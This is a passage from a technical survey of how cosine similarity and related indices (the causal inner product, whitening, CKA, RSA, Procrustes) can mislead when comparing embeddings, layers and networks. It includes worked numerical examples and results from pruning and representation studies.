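Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do not allow every such change at every layer. The clearest example of a change they do allow is at the final hidden vector. We can double the learned weight that the last normalization layer applies to one coordinate and halve that coordinate in every output vector, and all the predictions stay the same. This is the rescaling that Steck and colleagues describe. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*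 (2026) uses the same rescaling to move such weights into the next layer. The rescaling does not work in this simple form for models such as Gemma, which use one table of vectors for both input and output words.

The residual stream, the vector that successive layers add their outputs to, is more constrained. Once the normalization weights are merged into the next layers, the allowed changes, according to the same paper, are a rotation and a uniform change of scale, neither of which alters a cosine. If the weights are left in place, the allowed rotations are generally limited to reordering coordinates and flipping their signs, according to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026). So this particular objection doesn't apply to cosines between residual-stream vectors.

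Models that compute the same function can have different cosines between their keys. The dot products of queries and keys determine how much one token attends to another, so applying an invertible map to the queries changes nothing if the keys undergo the inverse map. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. KeyDiff could discard different tokens' keys in two models that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works in practice, but they object to explaining its success by angles that the model's function does not determine.

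Training returns one particular model, and Yao and colleagues agree that its cosines are facts about that model. They add that anyone who draws a wider conclusion must first show that the cosines are stable across training runs. This requirement seems right for a claim about how language models represent meaning, but a search engine only needs cosines that work for the one encoder it uses.

### The causal inner product

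Park and colleagues try to solve the problem by replacing the dot product with an inner product that makes unrelated concepts perpendicular. Inner products generalize the dot product to the form uᵀPv, where the matrix P sets how much each pair of coordinates counts, and each inner product has its own version of cosine.

Here, a concept is something about the next word that can change on its own, such as its language or its gender. The difference between the output vectors of "king" and "queen" gives a direction for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Language (English or French) and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot change to both languages at once. A causal inner product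 is one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

To find one, Park and colleagues assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable one. This leads them to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(w)⁻¹ v

where Cov(w) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. Using this formula amounts to whitening, which means transforming the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions and then taking the ordinary dot product.

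An invertible map changes both the vectors and their covariance matrix, and the two changes cancel in the causal inner product. Let "king" be (1, 1), "queen" (1, −1), "roi" (−1, 1) and "reine" (−1, −1). Their covariance matrix is the identity, so the causal inner product of "king" and "queen" is 1 − 1 = 0. If we divide the second coordinate of each vector by 10, its variance falls to 0.01, and the inverse covariance multiplies its contribution by 100. The causal inner product is still 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0, although the ordinary cosine has risen from 0 to 0.98.

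The formula still involves a choice, because making separable concepts perpendicular in d dimensions leaves d numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say they have no principle for doing so.

They tested the causal inner product on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related ones, such as different verb endings, overlapped. The ordinary dot product also "somewhat works" in LLaMA-2, though it gave word frequency a large overlap with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed to capture the concepts' relations, but the causal inner product still worked.

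In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) show that gradient descent, in a simplified model of next-word prediction, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular. This could explain why ordinary cosine can work even though the loss does not require it. But the contrast between LLaMA-2 and Gemma-2B suggests that we can't rely on this tendency.

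### Does whitening reveal meaning?

The causal inner product gives cosines that do not depend on the coordinates, but critics doubt that these cosines reveal much about meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the analysis from a follow-up by the same group, which applied whitening to hierarchies of concepts in Gemma-2B. Words for joy came out perpendicular to words for sadness, although opposites should point in opposite directions. Categories of random objects showed the same geometry as real categories, and so did untrained output vectors.

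The critique traces this to whitening itself. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all its output vectors perpendicular. Each word would then be similar only to itself, as in the bizarre result from matrix factorization. Real vocabularies are too large for that, but in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.022. Finding that two concepts are nearly perpendicular is therefore weak evidence about either of them.

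The overlaps in LLaMA-2 are more informative, but they too have a partly mechanical cause. Some pairs share a word, as "accept"/"accepts" and "accept"/"accepted" do. Because of the shared word, the difference vectors for these two pairs would have a cosine of 0.5 even if all three word vectors were perpendicular and equally long.

Park and colleagues got better evidence by changing the model's predictions. They used the causal inner product to convert the gender direction among output vectors into a change to the hidden vector. Adding this change to the hidden vector for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". Across a set of similar prompts, it barely affected the choice between "king" and "King". Predictions do not depend on the choice of coordinates, so neither whitening nor high dimension can produce this effect by itself.

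*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the causal inner product to place hidden and output vectors in one space. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether it helps to transfer a concept's direction from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening each language's vectors before aligning them beat alignment without whitening only 50.3% of the time. A control that kept the amount of stretching but randomized its directions won 51.0% of the time, so the directions specific to the causal inner product gave no detectable benefit. However, the researchers scored each transfer by ordinary cosine similarity, the measure that the causal inner product is meant to replace.

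## When unrelated inputs score as similar

Many encoders concentrate their embeddings in a few directions, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated inputs can have a high cosine similarity. If the embeddings were spread evenly over all directions, the similarity of two unrelated inputs would be near zero. Researchers usually measure anisotropy by averaging the cosine similarity over random pairs of inputs. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, did this for words in sentences, using the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. The average was above zero in almost every layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last, so the vectors of all words lay in a narrow cone.

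Unrelated inputs can have a high average cosine similarity because all the embeddings share an offset or because a few coordinates have very large values. An offset mostly preserves the ranking of pairs by similarity, but a large coordinate can ruin it.

### A shared offset

Suppose every embedding is the sum of a common vector of length 3 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Each embedding then has a squared norm of 9 + 1 = 10. The dot product of two embeddings is 9 plus the dot product of their individual parts, which is close to 0 for unrelated inputs when the embeddings have many dimensions. Unrelated inputs therefore typically have a cosine similarity of about 9/10.

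More generally, if the individual parts have a cosine of s, the embeddings have a cosine of (9 + s)/10. The offset squeezes the range from −1 to 1 into 0.8 to 1, but it doesn't change how the pairs rank by similarity, although the ranking can change somewhat if the individual parts differ in length. Subtracting the common vector from each embedding before taking the cosine recovers s.

The text encoder E5-large seems close to this case. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found an average cosine of 0.70 between random pairs, although no coordinate held more than 0.2% of the embeddings' total variance. On Hugging Face's *E5-large* page, the developers attribute the high scores to training with InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, a lead of 0.05 in cosine makes the positive partner about 148 times as probable as a negative,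 so the encoder can do well on the loss while using only a small part of the cosine range. The developers rightly add that only the order of the scores matters for search, but anyone setting a similarity threshold also has to consider their values.

### Rogue dimensions

Suppose an embedding has 101 coordinates. The first is 4 for half the inputs and 12 for the other half, regardless of their meaning. The other 100 form a vector of length 1 that encodes their meaning. We can compare the raw cosines with those after each of two repairs: subtracting the mean embedding, and standardizing, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.

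| Pair | Raw | Mean subtracted | Standardized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated meanings, first coordinates 12 and 12 | 0.993 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Unrelated meanings, first coordinates 4 and 12 | 0.967 | −0.94 | −0.01 |
| Same meaning, first coordinates 4 and 12 | 0.987 | −0.88 | 0.98 |

The raw cosine ranks an unrelated pair above the pair with the same meaning. Subtracting the mean changes the first coordinate's values from 4 and 12 to −4 and 4. This brings the average cosine over random pairs to about zero, but the first coordinate still determines nearly every score. Standardizing shrinks that coordinate to −1 or 1 and stretches the remaining coordinates to a combined length of 10, so the scores depend mainly on meaning. *IsoScore* (2021) makes the more general point that embeddings with a mean of zero look perfectly spread out when measured by the average cosine over random pairs,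 even if they vary much more in some directions than in others.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found coordinates like this in real language models and called them rogue dimensions. They split each cosine into the contributions of single coordinates, xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖‖y‖), and averaged these over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for 99.6% of the average cosine. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates accounted for 97%.

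A large but nearly constant coordinate acts as an offset, so Timkey and van Schijndel also tested which coordinates make the cosines differ between pairs. They removed the largest contributor and recomputed the cosines. The new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's last layer, but 99.8% in word2vec, an older encoder that gives each word one fixed vector.

### Frequent words

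Cosine can also be too low. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT's cosines with human judgements of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, using about 5,400 sentence pairs. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". The paper counted a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine passed 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training examples. Among the most frequent tenth of words, people judged that 54% of the pairs had the same meaning, but only 25% passed the threshold.

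Frequent words still had lower scores when Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of senses, which tends to be higher for frequent words and could have explained the effect. The effect also appeared between different words, after they controlled for human ratings of similarity. Their explanation is that BERT's vectors for a frequent word vary more from one context to another. For each of 39,621 words, they took the vectors of ten occurrences and measured the radius of the smallest ball that contains them. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. They also show how a larger ball can lower the cosine with another word, but their demonstration covers only two dimensions.

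Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, attribute the low cosine similarity between frequent words to vector length, because frequent words have longer average embeddings and cosine divides by length. This can't be the whole explanation, since changing only a vector's length leaves its cosines unchanged. Their correction, which raises the scores of frequent words, still partly worked on BERT, the only model they tested. It roughly halved the decline of cosine with frequency and found 84% of the same-meaning pairs instead of 75%, though precision fell from 0.64 to 0.61.

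### When another measure beats cosine

If a few large coordinates distort cosine, a measure less sensitive to large values should do better on encoders with such coordinates. Parupudi tested this with 19 similarity measures on seven datasets, using 19 encoders with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of the datasets contain human ratings of similarity, two label paraphrases, and two record whether one sentence follows from another. Parupudi scored each measure by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the measure ranks the pairs exactly as the labels do and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

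Nine encoders were "crowded", meaning that a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. The other ten were well spread. The table gives the average gain over cosine for some of the measures.

| Measure | Crowded encoders | Well-spread encoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spearman correlation between the two vectors' coordinates | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra distance (each difference divided by the size of the two coordinates) | +0.051 | −0.004 |
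| Manhattan distance (the sum of absolute differences) | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |

With the best alternative for each encoder and dataset, the average gain was 0.055 on crowded encoders and 0.001 on well-spread ones. Choosing the best alternative after seeing the results inflates these gains, but the rank-based measure alone gained almost as much. The alternatives probably help because they limit the effect of large coordinates. A coordinate ten times as large as the others counts a hundred times as much in a dot product, ten times as much in Manhattan distance, and only as the highest rank in a rank comparison.

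Encoders with a larger share of their variance in the largest coordinate tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the 19 encoders. GPT-2 was an extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and a gain of 0.148, but the rank correlation among the nine crowded encoders was still 0.88. The gain had a weaker linear correlation with the average cosine of random pairs (0.69) than with the variance share (0.95), which makes sense if a shared offset does little harm to rankings.

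Parupudi rules out encoder size and vector length as alternative explanations. Qwen2.5-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral both have 7 billion parameters, but they gained 0.067 and 0.004 respectively. Scaling every vector to length one left the gains almost unchanged.

Training is harder to rule out as an explanation, because most of the well-spread encoders were trained with a cosine-based loss and most of the crowded ones are plain language models. Only two encoders break this pattern. E5-Mistral was trained with a cosine-based loss but is crowded, and other measures improve its results. Multilingual BERT is a plain language model but is well spread, and other measures do not improve its results. Parupudi concludes that training matters only through the geometry it produces. Both encoders fit that conclusion, but two cases are weak evidence for separating the effects of training and geometry.

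#### The removal test

To test whether crowding is the cause, Parupudi removed the directions along which each encoder's embeddings vary most. Removing one direction from the crowded encoders cut the best alternative's advantage over cosine by 38%, and removing ten cut it by 87%. Cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions cut the advantage by only 10%, so the effect doesn't come simply from having fewer dimensions.

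The test cannot prove that crowding is the cause, because removing a direction also removes any other information it carries. On well-spread encoders, removing ten directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so their leading directions held useful information. Crowding also explains only part of cosine's weakness. On crowded encoders, removing directions closed only a third of the gap between cosine's original score and its score of 0.602 on well-spread encoders.

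### The repairs and their costs

**Subtracting the mean** removes a shared offset, along with whatever else the sample has in common. If we subtract the mean of a set of medical papers, two of them no longer score as similar just for being medical. This helps when comparing them with each other but may hurt when the collection also includes papers on other subjects.

*IsoScore*'s warning applies to reports that a correction worked. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, subtracted the mean from its embeddings of papers, removed the top direction and standardized the coordinates. The median cosine between pairs of papers fell from 0.833 to −0.010. Subtracting the mean would probably have produced most of that fall by itself, although the study calls removing the top direction the decisive step.

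**Standardizing** also handles large coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel compared corrections on four sets of human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean helped most models but not the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still dominated. Standardizing helped everywhere except in BERT's early layers. It also cancels any rescaling of individual coordinates, which is one way equivalent models can differ. However, it makes a coordinate containing mostly noise count as much as an informative one.

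Sometimes the better fix is to give the encoder text in the format it expects. *Fusion Embedding* (2026), which places text, images, video and audio in one space, measured an average cosine of 0.946 between captions when its text encoder received bare text. With the expected format, the average was between 0.61 and 0.64. Standardizing raised the share of searches that found the right item in the top ten by 11.5 percentage points with bare text, but by only 3.3 points with the expected format.

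**Whitening**, which also underlies the causal inner product, goes further than standardizing because it also evens out directions that mix several coordinates. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) applied it to seven encoders in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*. For GPT-2, the correlation between cosine and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.26 to 0.62 on one benchmark. For SimCSE, a version of BERT trained to spread out its sentence embeddings, the correlation on sentence pairs fell from 0.84 to 0.79. Plain BERT also got worse on sentence pairs in this study, but *WhiteningBERT* (2021) reports that whitening raised BERT's average score on seven sentence datasets from 63.0 to 67.8.

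Whitening can change a study's conclusions. Ono and colleagues ran ten tests of association on each encoder, such as whether European-American names lie closer to pleasant words than African-American names do. After whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Some of these changes look like corrections. In GPT-2, for instance, weapons lay closer to pleasant words than musical instruments did, and whitening reversed this. We can't use common sense to check the tests on race in the same way, and most of the results that lost significance came from those tests.

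Whitening also makes embeddings less useful for classification. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) tested eight encoders on seven datasets, and whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of the 56 cases. The average drop was 3 points for BERT, 7 for an OpenAI embedding model and 15 for LLaMA. A linear classifier could in principle undo the whitening, so the information may still be there but be harder to learn from. Some of the worst results may come from a poor estimate of the variance. LLaMA's accuracy fell from 90% to 61% on a set of 3,777 customer reviews, too few examples to estimate the variance in every direction of its 4,096-dimensional embeddings.

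**Removing the top directions** requires choosing how many to remove. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, the last layer of RoBERTa matched human ratings poorly. Removing one worked better for that layer, but no number significantly helped the last layer of GPT-2.

Large coordinates can also matter to a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting the rogue dimensions of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero barely changed the models' predictions. But in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues zeroed 38 extreme coordinates in the last layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 49.9% to 32.2%. Two other models, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, lost almost no accuracy. In most of the eight models they studied, such coordinates help to predict common words like "the".

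The largest coordinate can contain most of the information needed for a task. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned language models on five binary classification tasks, then classified the inputs by whether the coordinate with the highest variance was above a threshold. GPT-2's average accuracy was 79.7% with this coordinate alone and 81.9% with the full embedding. BERT's dropped more, from 83.6% with the full embedding to 69.4% with the one coordinate. Removing a coordinate before computing cosines doesn't damage the model, but the cosines may then miss information the model uses.

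### Reading a raw score

A cosine of 0.8 can indicate different degrees of similarity in different encoders. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared six text encoders on sentence pairs with human similarity ratings between 0 and 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another, although all six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well.

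With enough human-rated pairs, we can fit an increasing function that converts one encoder's cosines to the human rating scale without reversing the order of any pairs. In Tacheny's tests, between 29% and 73% of the pairs that scored at least 0.8 were truly similar before conversion, depending on the encoder, and between 79% and 86% were afterwards. The conversion depends on how the ratings were collected, and the converted scores were too low on two datasets whose raters followed different instructions.

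Without ratings, the simplest reference is the distribution of cosines between random pairs from the same encoder. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words averaged near 0, this would suggest that context hardly matters, but if they averaged 0.99, the word's vectors would be less alike than those of random words. The averages and standard deviations that Ono and colleagues measured before whitening show how much the reference can vary.

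| Encoder | Random-pair average | Standard deviation | Position of a score of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.074 | 10 standard deviations above average |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 0.386 | 0.094 | 4.4 above |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.068 | 0.3 below |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.024 | 6.4 below |

The random pairs should come from the same layer, kind of text and input format as the pair being tested. For single words, it also makes sense to match word frequency, because of the bias Zhou and colleagues found. If the distribution of scores is skewed, the share of random pairs that score higher is a better guide than the number of standard deviations.

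## Comparing different layers and different networks

Cosine similarity compares two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so it makes sense only if each coordinate represents the same thing in both vectors. Two embeddings from the same encoder meet this condition, but vectors from different networks usually don't. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out that there is no natural correspondence between the hidden units of different networks. Even two networks with the same design and training data can detect the same feature with different units if they start from different random weights. If the layers being compared have different widths, the cosine isn't defined.

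Suppose network A maps two inputs to (1, 0) and (0, 1), while network B maps the same inputs to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). B's vectors are A's vectors rotated by 90 degrees, so in both networks the two inputs are at right angles and 1.41 apart. If the next layer's weights were rotated by 90 degrees as well, the two networks would make identical predictions. Yet for each input, the cosine between A's vector and B's is 0, which wrongly suggests that the networks have nothing in common.

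The remedy is to compare the representations of different inputs within each network, and then compare the two patterns of similarity. Neuroscientists developed this approach because two brains don't have matching neurons either.

### Three ways to compare patterns

Two inputs give each network only one distance, which is not enough to form a pattern. We can add a third input, which A maps to (−1, −1) and B maps to (1, −1). B's vectors are still A's rotated by 90 degrees.

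**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) traces RSA to cognitive neuroscience. In the example, the cosine distances are 1, 1.71 and 1.71 in both networks, so the correlation is 1. Researchers can also use other distances, or correlate the ranks of the distances instead of their values.

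**Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA)** uses dot products instead of distances. Let X be a table of one network's vectors, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Let Y be the same for the other network. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

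where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The table XXᵀ holds the dot products between all pairs of inputs in the first network, and YYᵀ holds those in the second. The numerator ‖YᵀX‖² equals the sum of the products of matching entries in these two tables, and ‖XᵀX‖ equals ‖XXᵀ‖. So if we write out each table of dot products as one long vector, CKA is the cosine similarity of the two long vectors. It runs from 0 to 1, because the numerator is a sum of squares.

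In the example, each column already has a mean of zero, and both networks give the same table of dot products.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Input 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The squared entries in each table add up to 10, so CKA is 10 / (√10 × √10) = 1. If we double the first coordinate of B's vectors, the squared entries of B's table add up to 76, and the products of matching entries add up to 25. CKA falls to 25 / (√10 × √76) = 0.91.

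**Procrustes alignment** rotates or reflects one network's centred vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. One version measures it as the angle between the two tables of vectors after alignment, with each table treated as one long vector. Turning B's vectors back by 90 degrees places them exactly on A's, so the angle is 0. After the doubling, the best rotation leaves an angle of 16 degrees.

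The methods differ in which changes to one network's vectors leave the score unaffected.

| Change to one network's vectors | Direct cosine | RSA with cosine distance | Linear CKA | Procrustes (angle) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply all by the same positive number | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply each by its own positive number | No effect | No effect | Changes score | Changes score |
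| Rotate or reflect all together | Changes score | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Add the same vector to all | Changes score | Changes score | No effect | No effect |
| Stretch some coordinates more than others | Changes score | Changes score | Changes score | Changes score |

Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons for an index to change when coordinates are stretched, as in the last row, even though a network can often compensate for the stretching in its next layer. First, they prove that an index unaffected by every invertible linear map fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Some linear map can then turn any set of linearly independent vectors into any other set of the same size, so the index gives them all the same score. Second, they argue that the stretching carries information, because networks trained from different random weights develop similar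 directions of large variance.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the indices on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression, which predicts one network's vectors from the other's, did so 45.4% of the time, and several methods based on canonical correlation scored between 1.4% and 15.1%. CKA had no such advantage on transformers, where every index did reasonably well and some matched linear CKA.

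### Layers of one network

Cosine similarity can be used directly to compare layers joined by residual connections. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vectors before and after the layer share the same coordinates. If the layer adds nothing, their cosine similarity is 1 and removing the layer has no effect.

CKA is less suitable for deciding whether a layer can be removed. A layer that rotated every vector by 90 degrees would have a CKA of 1 between its input and output, but removing it would give the next layer vectors pointing in the wrong direction. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) warns that a high CKA doesn't show that a layer leaves its input unchanged.

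#### Choosing layers to prune

Removing whole layers, known as depth pruning, makes a language model smaller and faster. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores each layer by the average cosine distance between its input and output, and removes the layers with the lowest scores. Llama-2-13B kept 92% of its average score on 13 benchmarks with 10 of its 40 layers removed this way.

The average score can hide serious damage. The smaller Llama-2-7B kept 86% of its average score after losing 27% of its parameters, but its score on XSum, a summarization benchmark, fell from 19.4 to 0.67. Men and colleagues also pruned a compressed version of this model by the same proportion. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU stayed at 43%, but its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went from 8 to 41.

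In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) remove the block of consecutive layers with the smallest angle between its input and output, then train the model briefly to repair the damage. Llama-2 models lost 45% to 55% of their layers before their MMLU scores dropped to chance, but Qwen models lost only about 20%. Any pruning hurt mathematical and commonsense reasoning.

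Gromov and colleagues also removed the deepest layers, except the last, without measuring any angles. After the repair training, this worked nearly as well. The success of pruning is therefore stronger evidence that deep layers are redundant than that cosine can identify which layers to remove.

#### Why adjacent layers score high

Adjacent layers have high cosines partly because a given update turns a long vector less than a short one. The residual stream lengthens as it accumulates updates, while normalization keeps the updates themselves from growing with it. Men and colleagues show that in an untrained model the stream's length increases roughly with the square root of the number of layers. If every update has length 1 and is at right angles to a stream of length √L, the cosine between the layer's input and output is

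√L / √(L + 1)

This is 0.71 for L = 1 and 0.98 for L = 24. A high cosine in a deep layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer does little. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) calls some late layers "idle" because the cosines between adjacent layers exceed 0.95, but even random updates could produce cosines that high.

#### Small changes with large effects

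A layer can also make a small change that is essential to the model's answer. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 0.1) for a positive review and (0, −0.1) for a negative one. The cosine distance between the layer's input and output is only 0.00005 in either case. If a later layer detects the sign of the second coordinate and amplifies it, the model's answer depends entirely on that change.

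Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that, for any set of distinct labelled inputs, one can construct a transformer that has perfect accuracy but gets every answer wrong once the layer with the smallest cosine distance is removed.

They also removed the middle layers of three real models one at a time and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Removing layers with larger cosine distances tended to reduce accuracy more, but the correlation was only 0.46 for Pythia, 0.23 for Mistral and 0.15 for OLMo. OLMo's layer 16 had a very small cosine distance, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average.

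A layer's importance also depended on the task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 cut accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1% on a set of programming problems, while the cosine scores were similar across tasks. Hinostroza and colleagues recommend measuring the loss of accuracy directly, which requires a separate evaluation for each layer removed.

In *SimDiff*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that pruning by cosine alone worked fairly well on LLaMA2-7B, but that the performance of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B collapsed abruptly after a certain number of layers were removed. Their method also considers the length of each layer's update. With 25% of LLaMA2-7B's layers removed, the best version of the method kept 91.4% of the average score on ten benchmarks, compared with 88.5% for cosine alone.

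That lead comes entirely from one benchmark, WSC, on which the pruned model scored 60.6 and the full model 37.5. On the other nine, cosine alone did better, averaging 44.0 against 43.0 for the combined method. The results on Mistral-7B are better evidence for the combined method, which beat all the other methods tested there with 20% of the layers removed.

### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

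CKA ignores rotations, but it is very sensitive to inputs whose vectors lie far from the rest. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, consider two identical sets of vectors and move a single vector in one set further and further away. The dot product of that vector with itself grows with the square of the distance, so it eventually dominates its table. With n inputs, CKA approaches

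(1 / (n − 1)) × (squared length of the moved vector before the move / average squared length) × √D

where D is roughly the number of directions in which the original vectors vary. With 10,000 inputs, D = 9 and a moved vector of typical length, the limit is 0.0003, although 9,999 of the vectors are the same in both sets. In an experiment on 10,000 training images, the single vector had to move a very long way to produce a low CKA. Moving the vectors of a whole class lowered it much sooner, even when the move kept the classes just as easy to separate.

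Davari and colleagues then trained an image network to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs the same. The network's accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all its layers look as similar as possible, and 85.4% after they made them look as different as possible. It was also 85.5% after they made a chart of the CKA between each pair of layers resemble a Christmas tree. In the network trained for high similarity, the representations of some images of a single class had moved far away from the others.

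Ordinary training isn't designed to manipulate CKA, and Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. But they cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the late layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs. They also found fairly high CKA between the early layers of trained and untrained networks, even though their filters were very different. A high score therefore doesn't show that two networks have learned equally useful features.

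### Optimizing an index directly

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether a high similarity score guarantees that a representation contains the expected information. They used gradient descent to make random numbers as similar as possible to recordings from monkeys' brains, according to a chosen similarity index. They then tried to read information about the monkeys' task from the optimized numbers with a linear classifier.

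In one experiment, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots, and their brain recordings showed which one they were attending to. Synthetic data optimized to have a CKA near 1 with the recordings carried this information less accurately. The same happened when the researchers optimized the data for similarity under linear regression, with neither a penalty on the weights nor held-out data.

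CKA can miss such information because it gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. Cloos and colleagues show that replacing the data along one principal direction with noise of the same variance reduces CKA to approximately

1 − (squared variance in that direction / sum of squared variances)

Suppose the vectors vary in two directions, with variances 9 and 1, and the information about the task lies in the smaller one. Replacing that direction with noise of the same variance leaves CKA at 81/82, or about 0.99. The cosine of the Procrustes angle depends on the variances without squaring them, so it falls further, to 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees. High-variance directions dominate both measures, just as large coordinates can dominate ordinary cosine similarity.

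Cloos and colleagues rescaled the Procrustes angle to a score between 0 and 1. When they optimized this score and CKA together on one dataset, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. They found no general threshold for a good score. A Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough to recover most of the task information in one dataset, while another required more than 0.8.

### What unrelated networks score

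CKA can be high even when two sets of vectors are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score expected by chance grows with the ratio of dimensions d to inputs n. For independent random vectors that vary equally in all directions, it is roughly d / (n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.43 for 768 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096. Real networks concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the figure, but comparisons between networks of different widths remain unreliable.

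Depth also biases comparisons, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct both biases by shuffling one network's vectors so they no longer match the right inputs. They recompute the index after each of many shuffles and give a corrected score above zero only if the real pairing has a higher index than shuffled pairings usually do. If a study reports the highest score over all layers, they compare it with the highest score over all layers from each shuffle.

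They applied this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one network processes images and the other processes text. After the correction, this trend largely disappeared for CKA and other indices that use all the inputs at once.

Image and text networks still agreed significantly on which inputs are nearest to each other, but not on the distances between those neighbours. Chance affects this measure much less. If two unrelated networks each list the 10 nearest neighbours of every input in a set of 1,000, their lists should overlap by only about 1%. So the evidence supports a narrower hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns that a rising score on one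 index doesn't show convergence in every aspect of geometry.

### Choosing an index

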